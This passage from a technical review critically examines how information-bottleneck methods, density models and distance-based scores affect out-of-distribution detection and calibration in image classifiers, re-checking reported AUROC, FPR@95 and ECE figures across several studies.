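| Uniform noise | 4,892 | 0.11 | 8,987 | 0.10 |

An 8 consists of two loops, and the encoder has learned to represent loops from 0, 6 and 9. It therefore gives the 8 a code of ordinary size, so the rate is normal. But the combination of features doesn't match any one class, so the decoder divides its probability between several, which raises the entropy. Gondkar and colleagues found the same reuse of features with other digits. When they held out the 4, the network classified it as a 9 about 70% of the time.

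Noise has the opposite effect. Its pixels contain no digit, but they activate the encoder strongly and produce a code far from the reference. If the code mean accounts for most of the rate of 8,987 nats, it lies about 134 units from the origin, since R ≥ ½‖μ‖². The code mean of a digit with a rate of 15.95 nats lies at most 5.6 units away. As along the rays in the earlier proofs, a code this far from the origin has both a higher rate and higher softmax confidence, so the rate detects noise that entropy often misses.

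Compression made the network less confident on known digits, raising their average entropy from 0.01 to 0.03, while the average entropy of noise hardly moved. This is good for calibration but makes known digits harder to distinguish from noise by confidence. Compression may also make the network more confident on noise, though Gondkar and colleagues don't report the decoder weights that would confirm this. The penalty shortens the codes of training digits, so the decoder would need larger weights to keep their logits apart. Noise was absent from training, so nothing shortens its codes, and the larger weights would increase the network's confidence on it.

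The mean entropy of uniform noise is still three times that of known digits, yet the AUROC is only 51.3%. A minority of high-entropy noise images can raise the mean while the model classifies most noise images as confidently as known digits.

The rate's AUROC of 68.8% on the held-out 8 is harder to interpret, because Gondkar and colleagues define a high rate as the sign of an OOD input, but the 8 has a lower mean rate than the known digits. An AUROC above 50% is still possible if a few images of known digits have very high rates that pull up the mean. The score may also have been reversed for this test, so that a low rate counts as unusual. A reversed score would be useless in practice, because it would miss all the noise.

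They also repeated the experiment with each of the ten digits held out in turn, training for 30 epochs at β = 0.001. Entropy's average AUROC was 90.7%, ranging from 87.4% for the 5 to 96.0% for the 8. The rate's average was 72.6%, ranging from 50.9% for the 0 to 84.4% for the 9. Entropy therefore did better than the rate on every held-out digit, but the main experiment used the 8, the easiest digit for entropy to detect. They did not report results for the unpenalised network on the other nine digits, so only the experiment with the 8 supports the finding that compression itself improves detection of an unknown digit.

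### The fall in calibration error

Compression reduced the ECE on known digits by 38%, from 0.0135 to 0.0083. The unpenalised network was almost as overconfident as its accuracy allowed, since a classifier that was right 98.4% of the time but always 100% confident would have an ECE of 0.016.

Gondkar and colleagues conclude that when the compressed network is 95% confident, it is right about 94% to 96% of the time. This does not follow from the ECE, which averages over all predictions, because nearly all predictions on MNIST have very high confidence. If 2% of the predictions had a gap of 40 percentage points between confidence and accuracy and the rest had none, the ECE would be only 0.008. Predictions with mid-range confidence, where a threshold for requesting a simulation might lie, could therefore be badly calibrated without much effect on the ECE.

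### The combined rule

Entropy and rate detect different inputs, so Gondkar and colleagues flag an input if either score exceeds its threshold. They set each threshold at the 95th percentile of ID scores and describe the result as a 5% false alarm rate. At that setting, they report that the rule detects 92.0% of OOD inputs on average, compared with 60.1% for the unpenalised network's softmax confidence.

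The two figures are comparable only if both detectors raise the same number of false alarms. If the entropy and rate thresholds each flag 50 of 1,000 known digits, the combined rule raises between 50 false alarms, when both flag the same pictures, and 100, when they have none in common. For independent scores the expected number is 97.5, because 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. The combined rule may thus have nearly twice the false alarm rate of the detector it was compared with. Placing both thresholds at the 97.5th percentile would keep the total at 5% or below. This would probably not reduce detection of noise, but it could erase the gain on the held-out 8, where the rule caught 77.6% against 70.5% for confidence.

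AUROC avoids the choice of threshold, and there the combination helps on some inputs and harms others:

| OOD inputs | Better single score at β = 0.001 | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out digit 8 | 94.1 (entropy) | 86.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 88.0 (entropy) | 94.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 100.0 (rate) | 100.0 |
| Uniform noise | 100.0 (rate) | 100.0 |

On clothing, each score catches some pictures that the other misses. On the held-out 8, the rate adds mostly false alarms, and the combined AUROC is lower than both that of entropy alone and the unpenalised network's 89.4%. The reported average of 95.3% is high because two of the four sets are noise. Counting the noise as a single set would lower it to 93.7%.

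Even without the compression penalty (β = 0), uniform noise had a higher average rate than known digits, 4,892 nats against 3,061. The experiment also doesn't report an AUROC for that network's rate, so it doesn't show how much of the perfect detection comes from the penalty and how much from using a score that depends on the length of the code.

### Two other kinds of bottleneck

If VIB fails under strong compression because it loses information about the label, a method that compresses equally hard without that loss should detect out-of-distribution inputs better. *Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Pan, Niu and colleagues, 2020) partially tests this. Its network encodes the input as a code T, which is trained to predict the label, and a second code S, which is trained to reconstruct the input when combined with the label. Training also makes T and S independent, so information irrelevant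 to the label has to go into S.

Pan and colleagues compared this method with VIB, which they tuned until its code also held H(Y) of information about the input (2.30 nats for MNIST). At this level, VIB's code held 2.01 nats of information about the training labels and the disentangled code held 2.25. They then detected out-of-distribution inputs with ODIN, a post-hoc method that raises the softmax temperature and slightly alters each input before measuring confidence. With MNIST as the training data, the AUROC on photographs of indoor scenes was 94.6% for VIB and 99.4% for the disentangled code. On Gaussian noise, it was 98.8% for VIB and 99.7% for the disentangled code. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the gap on indoor scenes was larger, with 68.7% for VIB and 87.4% for the disentangled code.

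This agrees with Fischer's explanation. It doesn't show that compression helps, because the comparison includes no uncompressed network and only one level of compression. The CIFAR-10 figures also fail the consistency check. The 1.3% FPR@95 reported for the disentangled code on indoor scenes requires an AUROC of at least 93.8%. On a harder pair of photographic datasets, Tiny-ImageNet against CIFAR-10, the advantage over VIB was only 1.4 points.

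Alesiani, Yu and Yu (2021), in *Gated Information Bottleneck for Generalization in Sequential Environments*, compared a gated bottleneck with VIB and an ordinary network. The gated bottleneck learns a mask that switches off individual features, and it penalises the entropy of the features that remain. They trained fully connected networks on FashionMNIST and used softmax confidence to detect MNIST digits. The AUROC was 90.2% for the ordinary network, 90.6% for VIB and 93.0% for the gated bottleneck. With the threshold set to accept 95% of clothing images, the three methods also accepted 49.6%, 48.0% and 47.9% of the digits, respectively (FPR@95).

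### Calibration when the surroundings change

A bottleneck can help when an irrelevant feature misleads the classifier. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) studied this in classifiers trained on several environments, such as the same digits with different colour patterns. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that let the same classifier work best in every environment. One variant, IB-IRM, adds a bottleneck by penalising the variance of the features, which is a simpler quantity than VIB's rate. Both penalties are meant to make the network keep less information.

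Yoshida and Naganuma trained a network to separate digits below 5 from the rest in a coloured version of MNIST. In the two training environments, 10% and 20% of the low digits are green, but in the test environment 90% are, so a classifier that relies on colour will be confidently wrong there. As they strengthened the bottleneck penalty, accuracy rose and expected calibration error (ECE) fell in the test environment, where ECE approached its value in training.

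On three other datasets, they measured how much the ECE varied between environments, using three random seeds. A low variance means similar calibration everywhere:

| Training method | Rotated digits | PACS (art, cartoons, photos, sketches) | VLCS (four photo collections) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.21 | 19.86 | 17.97 | 13.35 |
| IRM without bottleneck | 3.61 | 23.62 | 65.99 | 31.07 |
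| IRM with bottleneck | 0.17 | 22.10 | 5.80 | 9.36 |

The bottleneck helped greatly on two datasets but not reliably on PACS, where ordinary training had a lower average variance and its results differed widely between seeds. Yoshida and Naganuma say the bottleneck had the smallest average variance of the methods they tested, but their table lists a lower value, 9.22, for IRM Game. A classifier that is equally overconfident everywhere has zero variance, so low variance does not guarantee good calibration. In their experiments, however, the methods with low variance were usually also well calibrated.

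All the test pictures in this study belong to known classes, so the classifier should label them correctly rather than reject them. Ignoring colour helps with that, but would hinder a system meant to detect changes in colour.

### Small images, few runs and easy outliers

With about a thousand test pictures of the held-out digit, sampling error moves an AUROC near 90% by about one point. Differences between training runs are a greater concern. Gondkar and colleagues report AUROCs for entropy on the held-out 8 at β = 0.001 of 94.7% in a preliminary run, 94.1% in the main run and 96.0% in the shorter run. The rate's AUROC was 68.8% in the main run and 63.8% in the shorter one. The 4.5-point gain from compression is larger than the spread in entropy's AUROCs, but its uncertainty is unknown without repeated runs of the unpenalised network.

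The choice of ordinary network matters even more. For FashionMNIST against MNIST digits, the ordinary network's AUROC was 73.2% in Alemi and colleagues' 2018 study, 88.4% in Fischer's and 90.2% in Alesiani and colleagues'. These networks differed in design, and the last figure uses confidence instead of entropy, but the 17-point range exceeds most of the gains attributed to bottlenecks. VIB improved on the weakest network by 10 points, using the same detection score, and on the strongest by 0.4.

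Some of the OOD sets are also so easy that a perfect result means little. MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, whereas uniform noise is medium grey on average, so a detector that measured only average brightness would separate them almost perfectly. Success on noise therefore gives little reason to expect success on an unknown object in a photograph. Detecting noise is still a reasonable minimum requirement, and one failure, such as VIB's 57.1% or the compressed network's 50.7%, is enough to refute the claim that compression improves detection in general.

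Current detection tests use harder pairs and stronger features. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) trains only a final classification layer on features from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model with fixed weights. It tests CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against street numbers, and CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD case. None of the bottleneck experiments above measured how compression affects detection on this standard near-OOD pair.

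## Experiments that join the bottleneck to a density or distance model

Two later bottleneck designs were tested on colour photographs, and both add an explicit model of the training data. IB-INN estimates how likely an image is under the training distribution. The Distance Aware Bottleneck measures how far an image's code lies from a set of learned prototypes. Because both designs combine this added model with a bottleneck penalty, an improvement over VIB could come from either component.

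### Density models can prefer foreign images

One obvious way to detect OOD inputs is to train a model of the density of familiar images and reject any image with a low density. A normalizing flow can compute such a density exactly. It is an invertible network, which maps each image x to a code z = g(x) of the same size and can recover the image from the code. The log density of an image is

log q(x) = log q(z) + log |det J(x)|

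The first term is the log density of the code under a simple reference distribution. J(x) is the matrix of the network's derivatives, and its determinant measures how much the network stretches the space around x.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this approach can fail badly. They measured density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ q(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density:

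| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (street numbers) |

Summed over the 3,072 values in an image, the log density of the average street number is about 3,300 bits higher than that of the average CIFAR-10 image, even though the flow was trained on CIFAR-10. Two other types of density model failed in the same way. However, a flow trained on street numbers does not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10 images. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an AUROC below 10% for a detector that treats low density as the sign of an OOD input, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and street numbers as the OOD data.

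Let P be the distribution of ID images, Q that of OOD images and q the model. Then

E_P[log q] − E_Q[log q] = KL(Q‖q) − KL(P‖q) + H(Q) − H(P)

Detection requires the left side to be positive. But if familiar images are much more varied than foreign ones, H(P) can exceed H(Q) by enough to make the left side negative, even when the model fits P perfectly.

Suppose each ID input has 3,072 independent values from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while OOD values have a standard deviation of 0.5. Under the correct ID model, the average OOD input has a log density 1,152 nats higher than the average ID input. Yet the two groups are easy to separate by their distance from the origin, which is about 55 for ID inputs and about 28 for OOD inputs. The density is highest at the origin, but there is so little volume near it that ID inputs practically never fall there.

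*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed rejecting inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. Its typicality test compares −log q(x) with the average over the training data. In the Gaussian example, the test easily rejects the OOD inputs, but it accepts an input whose first value is 55.4 and other values are all zero, because its density is ordinary.

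### How IB-INN makes a bottleneck from an invertible network

Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, use the typicality test in IB-INN, a normalizing flow that also classifies. An invertible network seems unsuited to a bottleneck because its code preserves the whole image. For such a network with continuous inputs, I(X;Z) is infinite, so the bottleneck objective is undefined.

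They solve this by adding a little Gaussian noise ε to the image, so the code becomes Z = g(X + ε). The noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, at most about a quarter of the step between neighbouring pixel values. This makes the information finite, though rounding would still recover about 95% of the original values.

The true distributions remain unknown, so Ardizzone and colleagues replace the mutual information with a cross-information. This averages over real data but takes the densities inside the logarithm from the model. For small noise with standard deviation σ and d pixel values, they show that

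cross-information ≈ −E[log q(x + ε)] − d log √(2πeσ²)

The last term depends only on the noise, so it does not affect training. The rest is the ordinary loss of a normalizing flow. Penalising information about the input in IB-INN therefore amounts to fitting a density model.

Ardizzone and colleagues describe this penalty as encouraging the network to amplify the noise, so that the image becomes harder to recover. But an invertible function leaves mutual information unchanged, a fact their own proof uses. Hence

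I(X; g(X + ε)) = I(X; X + ε)

whatever the network's weights. The cross-information exceeds this constant by the KL divergence between the true distribution of noisy images and the model's, and only that excess can fall during training. IB-INN's code thus holds the same amount of information about the image at every compression strength.

### One latent space for class and density

For classification, IB-INN gives each class y a Gaussian in code space with a learned centre μ_y and variance 1 in every dimension. Bayes' rule turns the class densities into class probabilities, and adding them up, weighted by how common each class is, gives the overall density of the code. Suppose there are two equally common classes with centres at (2, 0) for A and (−2, 0) for B:

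| Code | Probability of A | Log density relative to the centre of A, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 99.97% | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 50% | −1.3 |
| (2, 10) | 99.97% | −50 |
| (10, 0) | practically 100% | −32 |

The last two codes lie far from both classes, which shows in their densities but not in their class probabilities. For the OOD score, IB-INN adds the volume term log |det J(x)| to obtain the density of the image itself. In Nalisnick and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, this term gave images of street numbers their high density, although flows with a constant volume term also failed.

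The training loss, up to an overall scale, is

−E[log q(x + ε)] / d − γ E[log q(y|z)]

γ weights the prediction term, so a large γ means weak compression. At γ = 0 the model is a pure density model, and as γ grows it approaches an ordinary classifier. At γ = 1/d, about 0.0003 for CIFAR-10, the loss reduces to the usual likelihood of an image given its class. The loss then pulls codes towards the right class without pushing them away from the wrong ones, and the class centres tend to collapse together.

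### Accuracy, calibration and detection across the trade-off

Ardizzone and colleagues trained all their CIFAR-10 models with the same settings. They used four OOD sets: CIFAR-10 images with rotated colours, coloured drawings of the CIFAR-10 classes, CIFAR-10 images with weak noise, and ImageNet photographs reduced to the same size. All values are in per cent, and the last four columns are AUROCs from the typicality test:

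| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Largest calibration gap | Colours | Drawings | Noise | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-INN, γ = 0 | – | – | – | 70.7 | 85.7 | 91.1 | 55.8 |
| Likelihood given the class | 38.3 | 4.17 | 30.6 | 70.7 | 83.3 | 91.0 | 55.8 |
| IB-INN, γ = 1 | 89.7 | 0.54 | 3.3 | 78.8 | 67.3 | 77.2 | 54.6 |
| IB-INN, γ → ∞ | 91.3 | 0.81 | 13.9 | 57.0 | 90.3 | 50.2 | 54.4 |
| VIB | 93.2 | 0.81 | 26.6 | – | – | – | – |
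| Ordinary ResNet | 93.5 | 0.76 | 29.3 | – | – | – | – |

The middle setting has the best calibration. Its ECE is not comparable with those in earlier sections because it averages over all ten class probabilities of each image, most of them close to zero. Adding the density term cuts the largest calibration gap from 13.9 to 3.3 points and lowers accuracy by 1.6 points, compared with the same network at γ → ∞. The information in the code is the same in both cases, so the improvement must come from how the network arranges the codes.

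Plain VIB behaved much like the ordinary ResNet. Its average predictive entropy was 0.17 higher on OOD images than on ID images, compared with 0.18 for the ResNet and 0.38 for IB-INN at γ = 1.

The detection results are less favourable. Three of the four test sets show CIFAR-10 classes, so they test shifted ID inputs. On the ImageNet photographs, the only set with different content, the AUROC stayed between 54% and 56% at every setting. The typicality test lets IB-INN reject images whose density is too high, but it can't help when OOD and ID images have similar densities. The test sets did not include street numbers, which exposed the original failure. The experiment also reports no detection AUROC for VIB or the ResNet, so it doesn't show that IB-INN detects OOD images better than an ordinary classifier does.

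On CIFAR-100, the balanced model's largest calibration gap was 7.0 points, against 20.6 for the ResNet, but its accuracy was 57.4%, against 70.7%. Ardizzone and colleagues' conclusion that IB-INN almost matches standard classifiers on both datasets therefore holds only for CIFAR-10. The AUROC on the reduced ImageNet photographs was 50.8%, about chance.

Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, scaled the method to full-size ImageNet photographs. The network has about twice the parameters and computation of a comparable ResNet-50. They measured overconfidence as the error rate among predictions with at least 99.7% confidence, which should be no more than 0.3%. For detection, they used photographs with 15 kinds of corruption:

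| Weight on prediction | Accuracy | Errors at 99.7% confidence or more | AUROC on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 77.5% |
| 1 | 67.3% | 1.2% | 67.9% |
| 2 | 71.7% | 1.2% | 73.6% |
| 8 | 74.6% | 1.4% | 65.9% |
| 32 | 76.2% | 1.5% | 55.8% |
| ∞ | 76.3% | 1.5% | 44.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 2.0% | – |

Stronger density training reduced overconfidence but did not remove it, and it usually improved detection. Detection varied widely between corruptions. At a weight of 2, the AUROC was 96.5% for fog and 94.8% for Gaussian noise, but 30.9% for snow and 44.1% for changes in brightness. A two-sided test can score below 50% when the altered pictures have more typical densities than the clean ones. The altered pictures still show known classes, as do three of the CIFAR-10 sets.

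### A codebook of familiar codes

The Distance Aware Bottleneck (DAB) is closer to VIB. Both map each image to a small Gaussian code, but DAB replaces VIB's single reference distribution with several prototypes. Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) call this set a codebook in *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification*.

The method comes from rate-distortion theory, which asks how few bits can describe data if the description may have a given average error. In DAB, the things to describe are the code distributions of the training images. The description of each is the prototype that stands in for it, and the error is the KL divergence between the two. With K as the prototype assigned to an image, training minimises

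−I(Z;Y) + β { I(X;K) + α E[KL(p(z|x)‖q_K)] }

The first term rewards information about the label, as in VIB. The second penalises the number of bits needed to specify a prototype, and the third penalises distance from it. The parameter α sets the weight on distance. With one prototype, the objective is exactly that of VIB with a learned reference and compression strength αβ. Nothing is compressed if there are as many prototypes as training images.

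Training repeats four steps:

1. Update the encoder and decoder by gradient descent.
2. Assign each image to the prototypes with probabilities π(k|x) proportional to π(k) exp(−α KL(p(z|x)‖q_k)), so that nearby prototypes get most of the weight.
3. Move the prototypes closer to the codes assigned to them.
4. Recompute π(k), the overall share of prototype k, by averaging the assignments over the training images.

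The uncertainty of a new image is its average distance from the prototypes, weighted by its own assignment probabilities:

U(x) = Σ_k π(k|x) KL(p(z|x)‖q_k)

If the two prototypes in the earlier example are Gaussians at the class codes, 3 and −3, and α = 1, a code at 3 has an uncertainty of almost 0, a code at 0 has 4.5 nats, and a code at 8 has 12.5 nats. VIB's rate with a well-fitted mixture ranks them in the same order, so any advantage of DAB here must come from learning better codes and prototypes.

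### Results against ensembles, Gaussian processes and VIB

Apostolopoulou and colleagues trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with an eight-dimensional code and ten prototypes. They tested it on street numbers (far OOD) and CIFAR-100 (near OOD). SNGP and DUE, two of the methods they compared it with, end in an approximate Gaussian process, a model that bases its uncertainty on similarity to training data. DUQ measures the distance from one centre per class. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) fits a density to the features of a trained classifier. The AUROCs, in per cent, are averages over ten training runs:

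| Method | Street numbers | CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.6 | 89.2 | 96.2 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 97.0 | 91.6 | 96.6 |
| SNGP | 97.1 | 90.8 | 95.9 |
| DUE | 95.8 | 87.1 | 95.6 |
| DUQ | 94.0 | 81.7 | 94.9 |
| DDU | 98.1 | 89.4 | 95.9 |
| VIB, mixture of ten Gaussians | 71.5 | 66.3 | 95.9 |
| DAB | 98.6 | 92.2 | 95.9 |

DAB had the highest AUROC on both sets. Its lead over the ensemble on CIFAR-100 was only 0.6 points, but DAB needs one network instead of five and adds less than 0.1% to that network's parameters. Plain VIB had a far lower AUROC than the ordinary network, though the two had nearly the same accuracy.

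DAB's uncertainty also helps to detect misclassified images. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC for this task was 93.0%, compared with 95.1% for the ensemble and 89.7% for SNGP. Apostolopoulou and colleagues call this measure "Calibration AUROC", but it measures how well uncertainty ranks misclassified images above correctly classified ones, not how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. The decoder does not use the distance, so DAB can flag an unfamiliar image and still classify it with high softmax confidence.

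For ImageNet, they added DAB to a pretrained ResNet-50 and tested it on ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images from other classes:

| Method | AUROC on ImageNet-O | AUROC for mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 64.2% | 86.1% | 78.4% |
| DAB, whole network fine-tuned | 74.3% | 86.8% | 76.1% |
| DAB, ResNet-50 weights fixed | 73.2% | 86.6% | 74.7% |

DAB kept almost all of its gain of about ten points on ImageNet-O when the pretrained network stayed fixed, so the gain does not require a bottleneck on the whole network. The small lead in finding mistakes came from separately trained versions of DAB, with an extra penalty that pushed misclassified training images away from the prototypes. The comparison includes neither plain VIB nor another distance-based score, so it does not show how much of the ImageNet-O gain is specific to DAB.

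### Separating the bottleneck from the distance

The CIFAR-10 experiments allow a closer look, because Apostolopoulou and colleagues also tried other scores on the trained DAB network and varied the number of prototypes:

| Model and score | Street numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.6 | 89.2 |
| DAB, softmax confidence | 95.9 | 88.9 |
| DAB, predictive entropy | 96.4 | 89.1 |
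| DAB, distance from prototypes | 98.6 | 92.2 |
| DAB, distance, five prototypes | 96.8 | 91.2 |
| DAB, distance, one prototype (plain VIB) | 90.6 | 74.6 |

With softmax confidence or entropy as the score, DAB was within one point of the ordinary network on both sets, so bottleneck training alone barely improved these scores. The gain on CIFAR-100 appeared only when the distance was the score and the model had several prototypes.

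Adding prototypes was not enough to improve VIB, which did worse with a mixture of ten Gaussians than with one (66.3% against 74.6% on CIFAR-100). Apostolopoulou and colleagues found that ordinary gradient descent had grouped images of different classes under the same Gaussian, whereas DAB's alternating steps gradually drew images of the same class to the same prototype. This suggests that the way DAB learns its codebook is a major part of its advantage over VIB.

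The bottleneck penalty is still necessary for the distance to work. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 was only 70.0% at β = 0.0001, rose to 92.2% at β = 0.001 and fell slightly to 91.4% at β = 0.01. This is weak evidence that discarding information helps, because the penalty also holds the codes of familiar inputs close to the prototypes, and without that a large distance would mean little. Making the code itself smaller lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 87.7% with four dimensions and 67.8% with two.

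DDU is the closest comparison to DAB that models familiar features without a bottleneck penalty. It came within 0.5 points of DAB on street numbers, the far-OOD set, and within 2.8 points on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set. Modeling the features is therefore nearly enough to match DAB on the far-OOD set, while DAB's joint training may improve detection on the near-OOD set. The 2.8-point gap is only a rough estimate of that improvement, because the methods differ in other ways and DDU trained for 200 epochs here instead of its original 350.

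Kim and Yoon's 2026 work on density models also points to distance as the useful signal. They found that adding noise only to the street-number images raised a CIFAR-10 flow's AUROC to almost 100%, because noise increases those images' entropy. In practice, the foreign images aren't identified in advance, so their method compares each image with stored features of familiar images, taken from a separate pretrained network. It adds more noise to less similar images and then computes the flow's density. The method worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, without the image. In that version, the flow's input depends on the image only through the amount of noise, which the feature comparison sets, so that comparison supplies all the information that separates familiar from foreign images.

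The original failure also occurs outside images and in newer flows. Cao, Lu and Svendsen (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed it in speech with continuous flows, which transform data gradually along a path. Scores based on the geometry of that path detected mispronounced sounds better than likelihood did.

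## Tests on held-out classes and single-domain data

The Rochester researchers tested their theorems on two tasks that the usual benchmarks leave out: detecting held-out classes of the training dataset, and, after training on a single domain, detecting images from outside that domain. None of these experiments adds a bottleneck penalty or varies the compression strength, so they provide only indirect evidence about compression.

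### Faces, cars and food

For their adjacent OOD benchmark, Yang, Yu and Desell removed a random quarter of the classes from a dataset, trained on the rest, and tested whether a detector could tell the removed classes from the known ones. They used three random splits of each of three datasets: faces with seven expressions, 101 kinds of food, and cars in 196 classes defined by make, model and year.

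The baseline was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on the class labels and scored by softmax confidence. Two more ResNet-50s trained without labels. One used SimCLR, which teaches a network to give two altered copies of a picture similar features and different pictures different ones. The other learned to predict how far a picture was rotated. For both, the OOD score was either the distance to nearby training features or the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of all of them. A diffusion model repainted masked parts of each picture, and its score measured how much the result differed from the original. The last detector, CLIPN, compares pictures with written class names and needs no training on the dataset. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

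| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels, softmax confidence | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Rotation, nearest neighbours | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 |
| Rotation, Mahalanobis distance | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Diffusion, perceptual difference | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| Diffusion, pixel difference | 55.3 | 51.6 | 52.5 |
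| CLIPN, best of three scores | 58.7 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

On faces and cars, the self-supervised detectors performed close to chance, as the label blindness theorem predicts when the surrogate task is independent of the class. A heat map of the SimCLR network's gradients showed little response around the eyebrows and mouth, where people look to read an expression. On food, SimCLR did somewhat better than chance, so some of its features must have been related to the kind of dish.

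Despite the near-chance results, the features may have contained class information that these scores did not detect. Training a small classifier on the fixed features would have tested this, but Yang, Yu and Desell do not report the accuracy of such a classifier. They did use a nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs labels, to choose which version of each self-supervised network to keep, so if anything the choice favoured the methods trained without labels.

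CLIPN beat the supervised baseline on cars and food but did poorly on faces. Yang, Yu and Desell attribute this to the captioned pictures it was trained on. Many captions name the car model or dish in the photo, but a caption with the word "angry" may accompany a picture of a fist instead of a face.

Labels helped, but the supervised network's FPR@95 was still high, at 88.2% on faces, 88.8% on cars and 81.1% on food. Random scores would give 95%.

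### Why the usual benchmarks hide the failure

Most benchmarks take their OOD pictures from another dataset, so a detector can succeed with features that have nothing to do with the class. Yang, Yu and Desell showed this by testing SimCLR with the nearest-neighbour score on both kinds of input:

| Training data | AUROC on held-out classes | AUROC on CIFAR-10 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 52.0% | 99.7% |
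| Cars | 52.5% | 98.1% |
| Food | 61.1% | 99.8% |

Holding out classes exposes the problem only if the classes look alike. Aeroplanes and dogs differ in so many ways that almost any surrogate task captures some of the differences. With a quarter of CIFAR-10's classes held out, the same SimCLR detector reached 77.6%, compared with 85.3% for the supervised baseline. On CIFAR-100, the detector reached 68.8% and the baseline 78.3%.

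### Eleven datasets with one domain each

The theorem on domain feature collapse concerns training with labels, so it has to be tested differently. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues assembled Domain Bench from eleven single-domain datasets: butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, waste, plant leaves, rocks and yoga poses. They held out a third of the classes and repeated each experiment with five random splits.

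The held-out classes serve as in-domain OOD inputs, also called adjacent OOD. The out-of-domain inputs come from eight other datasets: MNIST digits, street numbers, textures, photographs of places, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and chest X-rays.

They trained three networks on each dataset. The first was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the class labels. The second was DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on a wide variety of unlabeled pictures, which they fine-tuned in the same way. The third was a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with supervised contrastive learning, a version of SimCLR that also makes the representations of pictures from the same class more similar.

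Their proposed remedy, the domain filter, puts a second network in front of the detector:

1. Pass all the training pictures through a frozen copy of DINOv2, which never trains on the dataset.
2. For each one, measure the distance to its 50th nearest neighbour, and set the threshold so that 99% of the training pictures fall below it.
3. Reject any new picture above the threshold as out-of-domain.
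4. Pass the remaining pictures to an ordinary detector that uses the fine-tuned network.

The filter can't detect a held-out class because a new kind of colon tissue still looks like colon tissue, so the second detector has to do it.

The FPR@95 values here very probably treat OOD as the positive class, so they give the share of in-distribution images rejected when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. The later paper from the same group uses that convention, and its figures for ordinary networks nearly match those from Domain Bench.

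The main results are averages over ten datasets, without the rocks. Each cell gives the in-domain figure first and the out-of-domain figure second, in per cent:

| Detector | Fine-tuned DINOv2, FPR@95 | Fine-tuned ResNet-50, FPR@95 | Contrastive ResNet-50, FPR@95 | Fine-tuned ResNet-50, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 65.4 / 43.0 | 61.8 / 38.9 | – | 78.3 / 87.4 |
| Energy | 65.0 / 37.3 | 65.3 / 41.4 | – | 78.0 / 87.6 |
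| ReAct | 64.2 / 36.4 | 71.9 / 47.7 | – | 74.4 / 84.9 |
| NCI | 66.7 / 35.3 | 74.5 / 36.1 | – | 73.3 / 88.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.9 / 25.4 | 64.4 / 25.8 | 61.5 / 32.9 | 76.1 / 91.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 62.5 / 18.5 | 59.9 / 16.2 | 62.3 / 34.7 | 78.4 / 94.4 |
| Filter, then ReAct | 64.3 / 3.7 | 72.3 / 4.1 | – | 73.8 / 99.1 |
| Filter, then nearest neighbours | 65.2 / 3.2 | 64.3 / 2.5 | 63.8 / 3.2 | 75.8 / 99.2 |
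| Filter, then Mahalanobis distance | 62.1 / 2.9 | 60.0 / 11.8 | 62.4 / 11.6 | 78.6 / 96.3 |

ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing the logits, and NCI measures how closely a feature vector aligns with the weights of the predicted class. For comparison, the nearest-neighbour score on frozen DINOv2 features alone had an FPR@95 of 79.7% in-domain and 0.9% out-of-domain.

Without the filter, the detectors made far more errors on pictures from other domains than they should on such easy inputs. On satellite images, the ResNet-50's softmax confidence even produced fewer errors on an unknown type of land use (41.3%) than on pictures from other domains (49.8%). But the domain features had not vanished, since the Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 94.4% and complete collapse would give 50%.

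### The colon tissue classifier

Yang and colleagues' abstract reports an FPR@95 of 53% for medical classifiers on MNIST digits. That figure is actually the average over all eight out-of-domain sets for the colon tissue classifier. On MNIST it was 38.2%. The full results for this network, in per cent, are:

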